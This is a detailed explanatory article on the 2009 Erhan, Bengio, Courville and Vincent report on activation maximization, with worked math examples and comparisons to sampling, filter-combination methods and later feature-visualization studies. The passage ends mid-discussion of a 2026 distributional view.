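# Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent's "Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (2009)

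## Deep networks in 2009 and the problem of reading their hidden layers

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* is a technical report by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, of the computer science department at the Université de Montréal. It is number 1341 in the department's series, dated 9 June 2009. The report introduced activation maximization, a way to find out what a single artificial neuron in a trained network detects. The method starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues tried it on two kinds of deep network, the deep belief network and the stacked denoising autoencoder, and compared the resulting images with those from two other methods.

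Erhan was then Bengio's doctoral student, working on understanding deep networks and applying them at large scale, according to the biography for Erhan's talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*. The thesis, Erhan (2011), has the same title and presents three articles. The first tests whether deep networks suit data in which many things vary at once. The second examines why a particular way of initializing such networks improves them, and the third uses pictures to study what units represent and which changes of input they tolerate. The 2009 report is part of this third line of work. It is dated 9 June. On 18 June, the same four researchers had a paper with nearly the same title in the spotlight and poster session of a workshop on learning feature hierarchies at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Montreal, ICML (2009).

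### Units, weights and gradients

The networks in question are stacks of layers, and each layer is a set of units, or artificial neurons. A unit takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. Erhan and colleagues use the word activation for this total. The unit then passes its activation, a, through the sigmoid function,

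sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. An activation of 0 gives 0.5, an activation of 5 gives about 0.993, and an activation of −5 gives about 0.007. For a whole layer at once, if x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the output is sigmoid(b + Wx). The first layer's inputs are the pixels of an image. The layers between the pixels and the final output are the hidden layers, and neither the data nor the correct answers specify what the units in them should compute.

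Training sets the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent. This requires a measure of error, such as how far the network's output for a handwritten digit is from the correct label. The gradient of the error lists the rate at which the error would change if each weight or bias rose slightly. Moving every weight and bias a small step in the direction opposite to its entry in the gradient lowers the error, and training repeats this step over many examples. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, starts at the output and works back through the layers. One can also hold the weights fixed and calculate how a unit's activation changes with each pixel. Activation maximization uses this calculation.

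### Training one layer at a time

Before 2006, researchers who trained networks by gradient descent from random starting weights typically got good results with one or two hidden layers and consistently poorer ones with more, as Bengio (2009) recalls in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*. A network with an extra layer can easily represent whatever the smaller network can, so lack of capacity cannot explain the poorer results. The notable exception was the convolutional network, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below and units at different positions share the same weights. Such networks often had five to seven layers, and in 2009 nobody had a settled explanation of why they trained so well.

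Bengio suspected that the lower layers of deep networks were badly tuned. The top two layers amount to a shallow network, and with enough units they can reduce training error to zero even when the layers beneath describe the image poorly. He hypothesized that the gradient contains less useful information as backpropagation carries it down through the network.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh published the remedy in 2006, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. Their algorithm trains the first layer alone on unlabeled images, so that it captures regularities in them. It then freezes that layer and trains a second layer on its outputs, and so on upward. This is called unsupervised pre-training. The second phase, fine-tuning, adds an output layer and runs ordinary gradient descent on labeled examples, starting from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones.

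*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) shows how much pre-training helped. Networks were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, from as many as 400 random starting points per configuration. With pre-training, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but performance worsened at five. Without it, error rose beyond two hidden layers, results varied more between starting points, and five-layer networks failed to train.

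The reason pre-training helped was harder to establish. Erhan and colleagues argued in the 2010 paper that it acts mainly as a constraint, placing the weights in a region that reflects the structure of the images and that later training rarely leaves. An ordinary constraint of this type should matter less as data accumulates, yet pre-training still helped in a large experiment that Erhan ran for Bengio's monograph. Two three-layer networks each trained on ten million distorted digits, and the one that spent the first 2.5 million on pre-training ended with clearly lower error. The proposed explanation was that the earliest steps of training largely determine where the weights end up, however many examples follow. Error rates could support or undermine such explanations but could not show what the layers had learned to represent, so the Montréal group wanted to look at the units themselves.

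Large networks today train without layer-by-layer pre-training. In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) dates its usefulness to 2006–2011 and compares it to an enzyme that helped the transition to deep learning and was then no longer needed.

### The deep belief network

The first of the two models in the 2009 report is a deep belief network (DBN) with three hidden layers. Its building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model with one layer of visible units, x, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units, h. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and no unit connects to another in its own layer. In the basic version all units are either on (1) or off (0), and the probability of a joint state is

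P(x, h) ∝ exp(h′Wx + b′x + c′h),

where b and c are the biases of the visible and hidden units and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The first term adds up the weights of all pairs in which both units are on, so states that switch on many strongly linked pairs are more probable.

Because units within a layer are not connected, the hidden units are independent of one another once the visible units are fixed, and hidden unit i is on with probability sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ). Likewise, once the hidden units are fixed, the visible units are independent, and visible unit j is on with probability sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ). The model therefore uses the same weights to compute a hidden description from an image and to generate an image from a hidden description.

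Hinton describes a shortcut for training an RBM, called contrastive divergence. The algorithm sets the visible units to a training image and updates all the hidden units. It then updates the visible units from the hidden ones, which produces a "reconstruction" of the image, and updates the hidden units again. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference between how often the two connected units are both on with the real data and how often they are both on with the reconstruction. After training one RBM, one fixes its weights and trains the next on its hidden states.

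A trained DBN can generate images. Its top two layers still form an RBM, and each layer below them takes its probabilities from the layer above. To draw a sample, as Bengio describes, one updates the top two layers in alternation, a procedure called Gibbs sampling, for many rounds until they reach a state typical of the model. One then samples each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. The resulting image is probable under the model, so it gives some direct evidence of what the model has learned.

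The same weights can also be used upward, as an ordinary layered network in which each layer computes sigmoid(c + Wh) from the output h of the layer below. Above the first layer, this pass only approximates the true probability that a unit is on given the image, because the exact value would take too much computation. The pass gives every hidden unit a definite activation for each image, which is the quantity that activation maximization maximizes.

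### The stacked denoising autoencoder

*Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), by Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, introduced the second model, the denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of functions: an encoder that turns an input x into a code h(x), and a decoder that turns the code back into something close to x. If the code has at least as many units as the input, the autoencoder could in principle just copy the input, and the code would then capture nothing about the structure of the data. A denoising autoencoder prevents this by corrupting the input before encoding it and comparing the decoder's output with the original.

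In the 2009 report the code is one ordinary layer,

h(x) = sigmoid(b + Wx).

During training a random corruption C(x) replaces x. Vincent and colleagues had set a random subset of the pixels to zero. Erhan and colleagues instead used salt-and-pepper noise, which sets each pixel in the subset to 0 or 1 with equal chance, because it seemed to suit natural images better. The reconstruction is

x̂ = sigmoid(c + Wᵀh(C(x))),

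with the encoder's weights transposed (Wᵀ) and a new set of biases c. The training error, for pixel values between 0 and 1, is

−Σᵢ (xᵢ log x̂ᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − x̂ᵢ)),

which grows as the reconstructed pixels depart from the clean ones. (The 2009 report labels this a KL divergence; its usual name, and the one in the 2010 paper, is cross-entropy.) For patches of natural images, whose gray levels fit this formula poorly, the group used a Gaussian version, which amounts to squared error. In either case the only way to lower the error is to infer the damaged pixels from the intact ones, and this takes some knowledge of how pixels in real images go together. Stacking proceeds much as for the DBN: the code h(x) from one trained layer becomes the input on which the next layer trains, with fresh corruption.

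A stacked denoising autoencoder (SDAE) has no counterpart to the DBN's sampling procedure. It consists of functions that map inputs to codes and codes to reconstructions, and it defines no probability distribution over the states of its top layer from which to draw a starting point. Bengio counts this as a disadvantage of stacked autoencoders in general, although minimizing a single denoising autoencoder's training error also raises a lower bound on the likelihood of a certain generative model. Erhan and colleagues nonetheless treated visualization by sampling as unavailable for autoencoders. This limitation mattered because stacks of denoising autoencoders had done as well as DBNs or better over eight vision tasks.

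### Why only the first layer's weights make pictures

Researchers already had a good way of looking at the first layer. A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so for digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, its 784 weights can be displayed as an image of the same size, called the unit's filter. These filters often look like pen-stroke detectors in networks trained on digits, and like Gabor filters in networks trained on small patches of natural images. Gabor filters are edge detectors with short bands of light and dark that fade out at the sides.

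A filter is also an accurate description of what the unit computes. The unit's activation is its bias plus the sum of each pixel times its weight. Among all images of the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), that sum is largest for the image whose pixels are proportional to the weights. The filter is therefore the image to which the unit responds most, up to overall brightness and contrast.

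None of this applies to a second-layer unit. Its weights attach to first-layer units, and the networks in the 2010 paper had 400, 800 or 1,200 of those. First-layer units have no spatial arrangement. Shuffling them along with their weights would not change the function the network computes, so any picture made by laying out the second-layer weights in a grid would be arbitrary.

If the two layers were purely linear, multiplying their weights together would again give one number per pixel, but the sigmoid between them prevents this. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises a first-layer unit's activation by 1. If the activation was 0 before, the unit's output goes from 0.50 to 0.73. If other pixels had already pushed it to 5, the output goes from 0.993 to 0.998, a change about fifty times smaller. How much a pixel matters to the second layer therefore depends on the rest of the image, so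 there is no fixed set of pixel weights to display. A third layer adds more of the same dependence.

In 2009, pictures of first-layer filters were common and quantitative comparisons of deep models existed, but there was little work on what the higher layers represented. Erhan and colleagues set three requirements for a method of visualizing those layers. The visualization had to lie in input space, the space of all possible images, so that a person could look at it. The method also had to require little computation and apply to as many kinds of neural network as possible. This last requirement rules out relying on samples alone, since only generative models such as the DBN supply them. The first requirement assumes that people can display and recognize the inputs, as they can with images and sound waveforms, and the group evaluated its methods only on images.

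## Three ways to picture what a unit responds to

Erhan and colleagues compared three methods for visualizing units above the first layer. They believed two were new: activation maximization, and generating images from a deep belief network while keeping one unit switched on. The third, from Honglak Lee's group at Stanford, adds up first-layer filters. They also considered and rejected a simpler option, showing the dataset images that excite a unit most.

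### Activation maximization

For a unit in any layer, activation maximization looks for the image that excites it most among all images of a given norm. (Berkes and Wiskott had earlier computed optimal stimuli for units with a quadratic response.) Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of the trained network, and let hᵢⱼ(θ, x) be the activation of unit i in layer j when the input is x. The preferred input is

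x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here "arg max" means the x that makes the activation largest, ‖x‖ is the norm of x, and ρ is a fixed positive number. The search leaves θ fixed and changes only x.

Without a limit on the norm, the problem usually has no solution. A first-layer unit with filter w and bias b has activation b + w·x, where w·x is the sum of each pixel times its weight. Doubling every pixel doubles w·x, so if w·x is positive, scaling up the image always increases the activation. In higher layers, the sigmoids in the layers below limit the activation, but it often approaches that limit only as the pixel values grow toward infinity.

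Once the input's norm is fixed at ρ, the input x* that most activates a first-layer unit can be computed directly, without a search. The sum w·x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the filter w and the image x. Only φ can vary, and the cosine is largest when φ is zero, so x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter rescaled to norm ρ. For a two-pixel filter (3, 4) and ρ = 1, x* is (0.6, 0.8), which gives w·x = 5. The image (1, 0) has the same norm and gives 3.

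For higher layers there is no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Draw each pixel at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels for digits or 12 by 12 for patches of natural images.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, and add a multiple of it (the step size) to the image.
3. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
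4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation has almost stopped rising, or for a set number of updates.

Gradient ascent works for any network whose gradient can be computed, including the stacked denoising autoencoder. The user has to choose a step size and a stopping rule, but in practice one step size suited all the units of a layer. A higher unit's activation can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a minor one. If different random starts lead to different images, the user can average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. In the experiments, most starts led to roughly the same image.

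Rescaling controls the norm of the whole image but not the value of any single pixel, so pixels can fall below 0 or above 1, outside the range of digit images. The group tried keeping them between 0 and 1 on MNIST and got worse pictures. They argued that they were looking for something like a filter, which need not be a possible input. This seems reasonable, since first-layer filters also have negative entries wherever ink lowers the unit's activation. But it means a preferred input does not predict what inputs the unit will receive from the data.

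The definition also leaves out other units. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of an image classifier with one output unit for hartebeests and one for impalas, two similar antelopes. An image that maximizes the hartebeest unit is likely to activate the impala unit strongly too, perhaps even more than the hartebeest unit. To find what is distinctive about a unit, they recommend maximizing exp(aᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), where aᵢ is the unit's activation and the sum is over all the units in the layer. This ratio rises when the chosen unit's activation grows relative to the others.

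### Showing images from the dataset instead

The simplest way to find an input that excites a unit is to run the whole dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues had three objections to this. It is unclear how many images to keep for each unit, or how to combine them to find what they have in common. Finally, perhaps only part of each image excites the unit, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. They concluded that there was no need to limit the search to existing images.

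Nguyen and colleagues later added that the most informative images may not be in the dataset, and that the top nine images may all show just one of several things the unit responds to. If the top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit could be detecting either the bird or the branch.

These are all reasons to expect synthetic images to be more informative. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They made their synthetic images with a 2017 method based on activation maximization, which adds constraints to make the results look more natural. They visualized whole feature maps, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. In each trial, a participant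 studied reference images for one feature map, including both strongly and weakly activating ones. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the feature map, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs from the dataset. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 91 ± 3% with photographs. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73 ± 4%) than with synthetic images (64 ± 5%). Experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing feature maps known for clear visualizations made no significant difference.

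These results weaken the first two objections. Nine images helped more than one, and people evidently worked out what the photographs had in common. The task somewhat favored photographs, because the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural inputs. They tested only one visualization method and only photographs with extreme activations, so the margin could differ in other settings, such as a network trained on handwritten digits and visualized with the plain 2009 algorithm.

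Testing the third objection, about which part of an image matters, required a different experiment. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants judged which copy still activated the feature map more strongly. Synthetic images should help most on this task if they isolate the feature that matters. Accuracy was about 68 ± 4% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives (which included photographs), and 60 ± 3% with no reference images. Synthetic images therefore helped somewhat but had no significant advantage over photographs.

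Newer synthetic methods may do better. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximizing activation. In a study with 42 participants, people answered 95.24% of questions about inner units correctly with these images, against 88.89% and 87.30% with two older methods. The study had no condition with photographs alone, so it does not show whether synthetic images have closed the gap with photographs. For inner units, the reference images are the dataset crops that excite the unit most, so the method depends on the dataset search that Erhan's group rejected.

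Researchers often use both dataset images and synthetic ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses dataset images to show how a unit behaves on ordinary inputs, and synthetic images to help isolate what causes it to activate. It samples the dataset images from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, because the top images alone can make the unit's meaning look simpler than it is.

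### Sampling with one unit switched on

One can also look at the images a deep belief network generates when a particular unit is on. Hinton and colleagues had done this with their digit network, whose top RBM included a label unit for each of the ten digits. They held one label unit on (clamped it) while the other units kept changing, and the network produced images of that digit.

Erhan and colleagues instead clamped a hidden unit at 1 and sampled images from the network. To study unit i in layer j, they used only the first j layers, so that layers j − 1 and j formed the top RBM. They started a Gibbs chain in this RBM from a random state and sampled down to the pixels every 100 rounds. The images come from the distribution p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1), where hᵢⱼ now stands for the unit's on-or-off state. One can display many of them, or average them pixel by pixel to estimate the expected image E[x |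 hᵢⱼ = 1].

The only setting to choose is the number of samples. However, the sampling chain must move freely among the different kinds of image that are probable when the unit is on. Such chains sometimes stay near one kind for a long time, and the average then overrepresents that kind. The method also stops working once supervised fine-tuning has changed the weights, because the network is then no longer a generative model to sample from.

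Bayes' rule connects the expected image with the preferred input:

p(hᵢⱼ = 1 | x) = p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1) p(hᵢⱼ = 1) / p(x).

The left side is the probability that the unit is on given the image. It rises with the unit's activation, so activation maximization approximately maximizes it. This is approximate because, above the first layer, the upward pass only estimates the probability, and because gradient ascent may not find the global maximum. On the right, p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1) is the distribution that the sampling method draws from.

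If this distribution is concentrated at a single image, x⁺, the average of the samples is x⁺. The right side of the equation is zero for every other image, so the probability that the unit is on also peaks at x⁺, and the two methods agree. Erhan and colleagues add that the methods should still give very similar results if p(x | hᵢⱼ = 1) is concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with p(x), the distribution of all images that the model generates. The derivation leaves out the constraint on the norm, so x⁺ would also need a norm near ρ for the methods to agree.

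The assumption cannot hold exactly for a sigmoid unit, because its probability of being on is above zero for every image. It can also fail badly when a unit responds to several quite different images, which the nonlinearities between layers allow. The average of the samples is then a blend that may resemble none of those images, while activation maximization would return an image at one of the peaks in the unit's activation.

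The division by p(x) makes a further difference. Suppose a common image has probability 0.01 under the model and switches the unit on 90% of the time, while a strange image has probability 0.00001 and switches it on 99% of the time. Activation maximization ranks the strange image higher, but with the unit clamped, the sampler produces the common one about 900 times as often. Nguyen and colleagues later included p(x) explicitly in a search rule with two main parts. One part moves the image toward a higher probability that the unit is on, and the other moves it toward images that are probable in general. Plain activation maximization has only the first part, which helps to explain why sampled images looked like whole digits while the images it found looked more like partial digits. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the partial digits might describe the unit more accurately, since a whole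 sampled digit also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it.

### Adding up the filters of the layer below

The third method appeared first in Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They trained a two-layer DBN on 14-by-14 patches of natural images, with a penalty that kept each hidden unit off most of the time. To picture a second-layer unit, they multiplied each first-layer filter by the weight connecting it to that unit, and added up the results. If the filters are the rows of the matrix W and the second-layer unit's weights form the column v, the picture is

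v′W = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …,

where wₖ is the filter of first-layer unit k.

The pictures showed contours, corners and junctions of edges. The method suited this network because most second-layer weights were close to zero and a few strong ones determined the result. Lee and colleagues also measured how their units responded to pairs of lines at different angles. The four units they displayed responded most when the lines matched their strongest first-layer filters, so for these units the pictures agreed with the measured responses.

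Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, moved to larger images and a third layer. They pictured each third-layer unit by treating the second-layer pictures as filters and combining them in the same way. In networks trained on photographs of faces or cars, the second-layer pictures resembled parts of these objects, and the third-layer pictures combined the parts into larger structures.

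Erhan and colleagues say the method keeps only the most strongly connected filters at each layer, and they raise three objections to it. First, there is no clear automatic way to decide how many filters to keep, and they chose 100 for their own networks by judging the pictures. Second, leaving out the weaker connections can mislead. If a unit has 10 connections of weight 1 and 390 of weight 0.1, and all the units below are fully on, the strong connections contribute 10 to its activation and the weak ones 39. Third, the sum bypasses the nonlinearity between the layers.

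The gradient shows how much this nonlinearity matters. Leaving out biases, a second-layer unit has activation h = v′sigmoid(Wx). Write s = sigmoid(Wx) for the outputs of the first layer. If pixel j rises slightly, the activation of first-layer unit k changes at the rate Wₖⱼ. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), so the unit's output changes at the rate sₖ(1 − sₖ)Wₖⱼ, and the weight vₖ carries this change up to h. Adding up over all first-layer units and collecting the pixels gives

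∂h/∂x = v′ diag(s(1 − s)) W,

where diag(…) is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The slope is 0.25 when a first-layer unit's activation is 0 and falls toward zero as the unit saturates, with its output nearing 0 or 1. If no unit is near saturation, all the slopes are roughly 0.25, so the gradient points roughly along v′W and Lee's picture is close to the direction of a gradient step. Without biases, the match is exact for a blank image because every activation is 0.

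The two methods remain related at the end of the search. At the preferred input x*, the gradient points along x*, because otherwise a small move at constant norm would raise the activation. For a second-layer unit, this gradient is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so x* is too, up to scale. Its weights are vₖsₖ(1 − sₖ) instead of vₖ, so the filters of saturated units contribute less.

### A worked example with two pixels

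Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a second-layer unit with activation

h = sigmoid(2x₁) + 0.5 sigmoid(2x₂).

The first layer has two units, with filters (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the second-layer weights are 1 and 0.5. The norm and step size are both 1, and the starting image is (0, 1).

At the start, the first-layer outputs are 0.5 and 0.881, so the slopes are 0.25 and 0.105. The gradient is (1 × 0.25 × 2, 0.5 × 0.105 × 2) = (0.5, 0.105). Adding it to the image gives (0.5, 1.105), and dividing by the norm, 1.213, gives (0.41, 0.91). The gradient there is (0.424, 0.120), and the same procedure gives (0.63, 0.78). Further steps approach the maximum, near (0.83, 0.56). The linear method adds the weighted filters, 1 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (2, 1), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to norm 1.

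| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Activation h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.940 |
| After one step | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.126 |
| After two steps | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.192 |
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.217 |
| Linear combination | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.212 |

The last two rows differ because the first unit saturates. At (0.89, 0.45) its output is already 0.857 and its slope has dropped to 0.123, while the second unit's slope is still 0.206. The gradient there is (0.245, 0.206), a ratio of about 1.2 to 1, whereas the linear method uses 2 to 1. Shifting some of the image's fixed norm from x₁ to x₂ therefore raises the activation until the image reaches (0.83, 0.56), though only from 1.212 to 1.217. Dropping the weaker filter altogether makes a larger difference, since the image becomes (1, 0) and the activation falls to 1.131.

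The size of the gap depends on the norm. With ρ = 0.1, neither unit comes near saturation, and both methods give the direction (0.89, 0.45). With ρ = 3, both units saturate, and the direction of the preferred input moves to about (0.75, 0.66), while the linear method still gives (0.89, 0.45). ρ affects only the brightness and contrast of the picture for a first-layer unit, but it can change the pattern itself for higher units, so rescaling to the average norm of the data in step 3 of the algorithm partly determines which image the search finds.

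## Does a unit have a single preferred input? The 2009 experiments and larger images

If a unit's activation has several peaks, the image that gradient ascent finds can depend on the starting image as well as on the norm. A single image will then describe the unit badly. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search for each unit from nine random images. To their surprise, the starting image seemed to make little difference.

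### The data and the networks

The group used two sets of images. The first was an extended version of the MNIST digits, which Loosli, Canu and Bottou had made by applying random elastic deformations to the originals. Its training set held 2.5 million images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The second was a set of 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. Olshausen and Field had whitened the source images, which evens out the strength of coarse and fine patterns.

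The group trained a DBN and an SDAE, both with three hidden layers, on each dataset. They chose the learning rates, the number of units per layer and the SDAE's corruption level by comparing errors on held-out images. For digits, they compared classification error after supervised fine-tuning. The natural image patches had no labels, so they compared reconstruction error instead, using only the first RBM's error for the DBN. The digit networks shown in the pictures had only unsupervised training, because fine-tuning would have made it impossible to sample from the DBN.

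### One pattern from nine starts

Most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close to one another. Erhan and colleagues concluded that a unit's response appears to be unimodal, or at least that the search reliably finds its maximum.

They had reason to expect otherwise. At a fixed norm, a first-layer unit has exactly one peak, but one extra layer is enough to produce two. Take a two-pixel image of norm 1 and a second-layer unit with activation

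h = sigmoid(10x₁ − 9) + sigmoid(10x₂ − 9).

The activation is about 0.73 near (1, 0) and near (0, 1), but only about 0.25 halfway between them. Gradient ascent with small steps climbs to whichever peak is nearer. A third-layer unit combines hundreds of such terms and could have many peaks. Either the group was "consistently lucky", as they put it, or training on these images produced units with simpler responses than the architecture allows.

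The published evidence for this is thin. The report shows the results of all nine starts for only four units per dataset, all from the third layer of the SDAE. It describes the final activations as close but doesn't give their values, and it doesn't measure how similar the patterns were. Nine starts can also miss a peak. If one random start in ten led to a second peak, all nine would miss it 39% of the time.

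All nine searches also began in the same general region of input space. Each pixel started at a random value between 0 and 1, so every starting image was mid-gray with added noise. Two such images are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas two images with random positive and negative pixels are nearly at right angles. Later researchers saw similar convergence in other networks, but Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that it also happens with units known to respond to several distinct kinds of image. So convergence is good evidence that the search is repeatable, but much weaker evidence that the unit has one peak.

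### Pseudo-digits, gratings and corners

A repeatable pattern would still be uninformative about a unit if it excited every other unit equally. To check for this, Erhan and colleagues fed each preferred input to the network and recorded the outputs of all the units. They arranged the results in a square grid, with one row per image and one column per unit, and normalized it so that units responding to nearly everything would not dominate. The largest values lay on the diagonal, which pairs each image with its own unit, so the patterns were mostly specific. However, the normalization hides how many units were unselective, and the check used only synthetic images.

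The patterns grew more complicated from layer to layer. In the digit networks, some third-layer units had preferred inputs that looked like pseudo-digits, shapes with the strokes and curves of a numeral that match no actual digit. In the networks trained on natural patches, the DBN's second layer contained gratings (parallel light and dark stripes), and the SDAE's second and third layers included corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues also reported convergence and more complicated features at higher layers after supervised training, but showed no pictures.

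On natural image patches, the SDAE's first-layer filters were the familiar Gabor-like edge detectors. The DBN's first-layer filters were not, and they lacked the smooth, localized look that researchers associated with a good model of natural images. The group might have discarded the DBN if they had judged it by these filters alone, but activation maximization revealed a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings in its second layer.

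Osindero and Hinton had shown that RBMs can learn Gabor-like filters, but in these experiments the RBMs that did so never had the lowest reconstruction error. The learning rate seemed to determine which type of filter appeared. The case is a good reason not to judge a deep network by its first layer, but it doesn't show that this DBN was a good model, since the only evidence for that was that its upper layers looked interesting.

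### The three methods side by side

The group compared all three methods on the second layer of the DBN, showing 36 units for digits and 144 for natural patches. With natural patches, clamping a unit and sampling gave images with roughly the same pattern. With digits, the samples for each unit fell into one or two kinds, and their average looked like a digit or like two digits superimposed. This can be consistent with the single pattern that activation maximization found, although the two results seem to conflict. If a unit detects a stroke common to two digits, its one preferred input would be that stroke, and the DBN would complete the stroke into either digit.

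Many of the pictures from the three methods shared features. Activation maximization gave the sharpest results, and the linear combination seemed to recover only parts of them. Erhan and colleagues found activation maximization the most interesting of the three, but acknowledged that they had no objective way to rank them. They regarded it and sampling as complementary. The viewer must work out which images would contain a feature produced by activation maximization, or what the images produced by sampling have in common.

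### The failure at 20 by 20 pixels

When the group moved from 12-by-12 to 20-by-20 patches of natural images, activation maximization no longer converged to a single pattern. Sampling also failed, because the DBN generated many different kinds of image when a unit was clamped, and their average was meaningless.

Erhan and colleagues blamed the complexity of the data. The number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation, because a 20-by-20 patch has 400 pixels and a digit image has 784. Digits follow a few templates, and a 12-by-12 patch has room for little more than an edge or two, but a larger patch can contain many arrangements of edges and textures. Erhan and colleagues suspected that their methods had worked because the data were simple, which would also explain the apparent unimodality.

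They still expected the methods to work on large images in convolutional versions of deep networks, which several groups were then developing. This is reasonable for the lower layers, where each unit receives input from a small patch whatever the image's size. In higher layers, the patches grow until they cover most of the image, so the original difficulty could return.

### Convolutional networks and penalties

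Le, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), used activation maximization on a deep autoencoder trained without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million labeled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They visualized its output units, one per class, by searching for the image I that maximizes

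S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the activation of the class unit, before the network converts activations into probabilities. The second term is a penalty on the squared norm, and λ sets its strength. Pixel values here are differences from the average training image, which the group added back for display.

This is very close to the 2009 method. If I* is the best image under this rule, no image of the same norm can have a higher activation, because it would have the same penalty and therefore a higher total score than I*. So I* also solves the 2009 problem, with ρ equal to the norm of I*. The pictures showed recognizable parts and textures of the classes, often several in one image. Each search started only from a blank image, so the experiment doesn't show whether other starting images would lead to the same result. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the class probability, the ratio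 that the 2019 survey recommends for finding what is distinctive about a unit. The results were less clear. They attributed this to the search being able to raise the ratio by suppressing other classes.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, considered these images only slightly discernible. They argued that without stronger constraints, gradient ascent finds "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and copies of a motif scattered without overall structure. They tentatively attributed the fine patterns to differences in first-layer activation. In networks like theirs, first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the finest. The connections from the fine filters would need larger weights for both kinds to influence the second layer, and those weights would then amplify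 fine detail in the gradient at the pixels.

Their remedy was to modify the image after every gradient step, in up to four ways:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which holds back extreme values.
- Blurring, applied every few steps, removes fine detail.
- Norm clipping sets the faintest pixels to zero.
- Contribution clipping sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. It estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient, then adding up over the three colors and ignoring the sign.

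The network took color images of 227 by 227 pixels, so the search ran over about 155,000 numbers, compared with 400 for the patches on which the 2009 method had failed. Yosinski and colleagues found that one could nearly always guess an output unit's class from a set of its images. Images for units in inner layers showed edges, wheels, eyes and faces. But the results did not support the idea that each unit has a single preferred input. Images from different starting points varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first layer whose units connect to the whole image.

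The same experiments also show how much these images depend on the constraints. The group tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that looked good and complemented one another. One used light decay and blurring with no clipping, while another zeroed the 90% of pixels that contributed least. For the gorilla unit, the four combinations produced images that ranged from smooth shapes to fine texture, and from full frames to sparse outlines. The network and the unit were the same, so these differences came entirely from the settings. Someone who saw only the blurred version could not tell whether the unit was insensitive to fine hair or the blurring had removed it.

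Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express the problem in terms of probability. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R any penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

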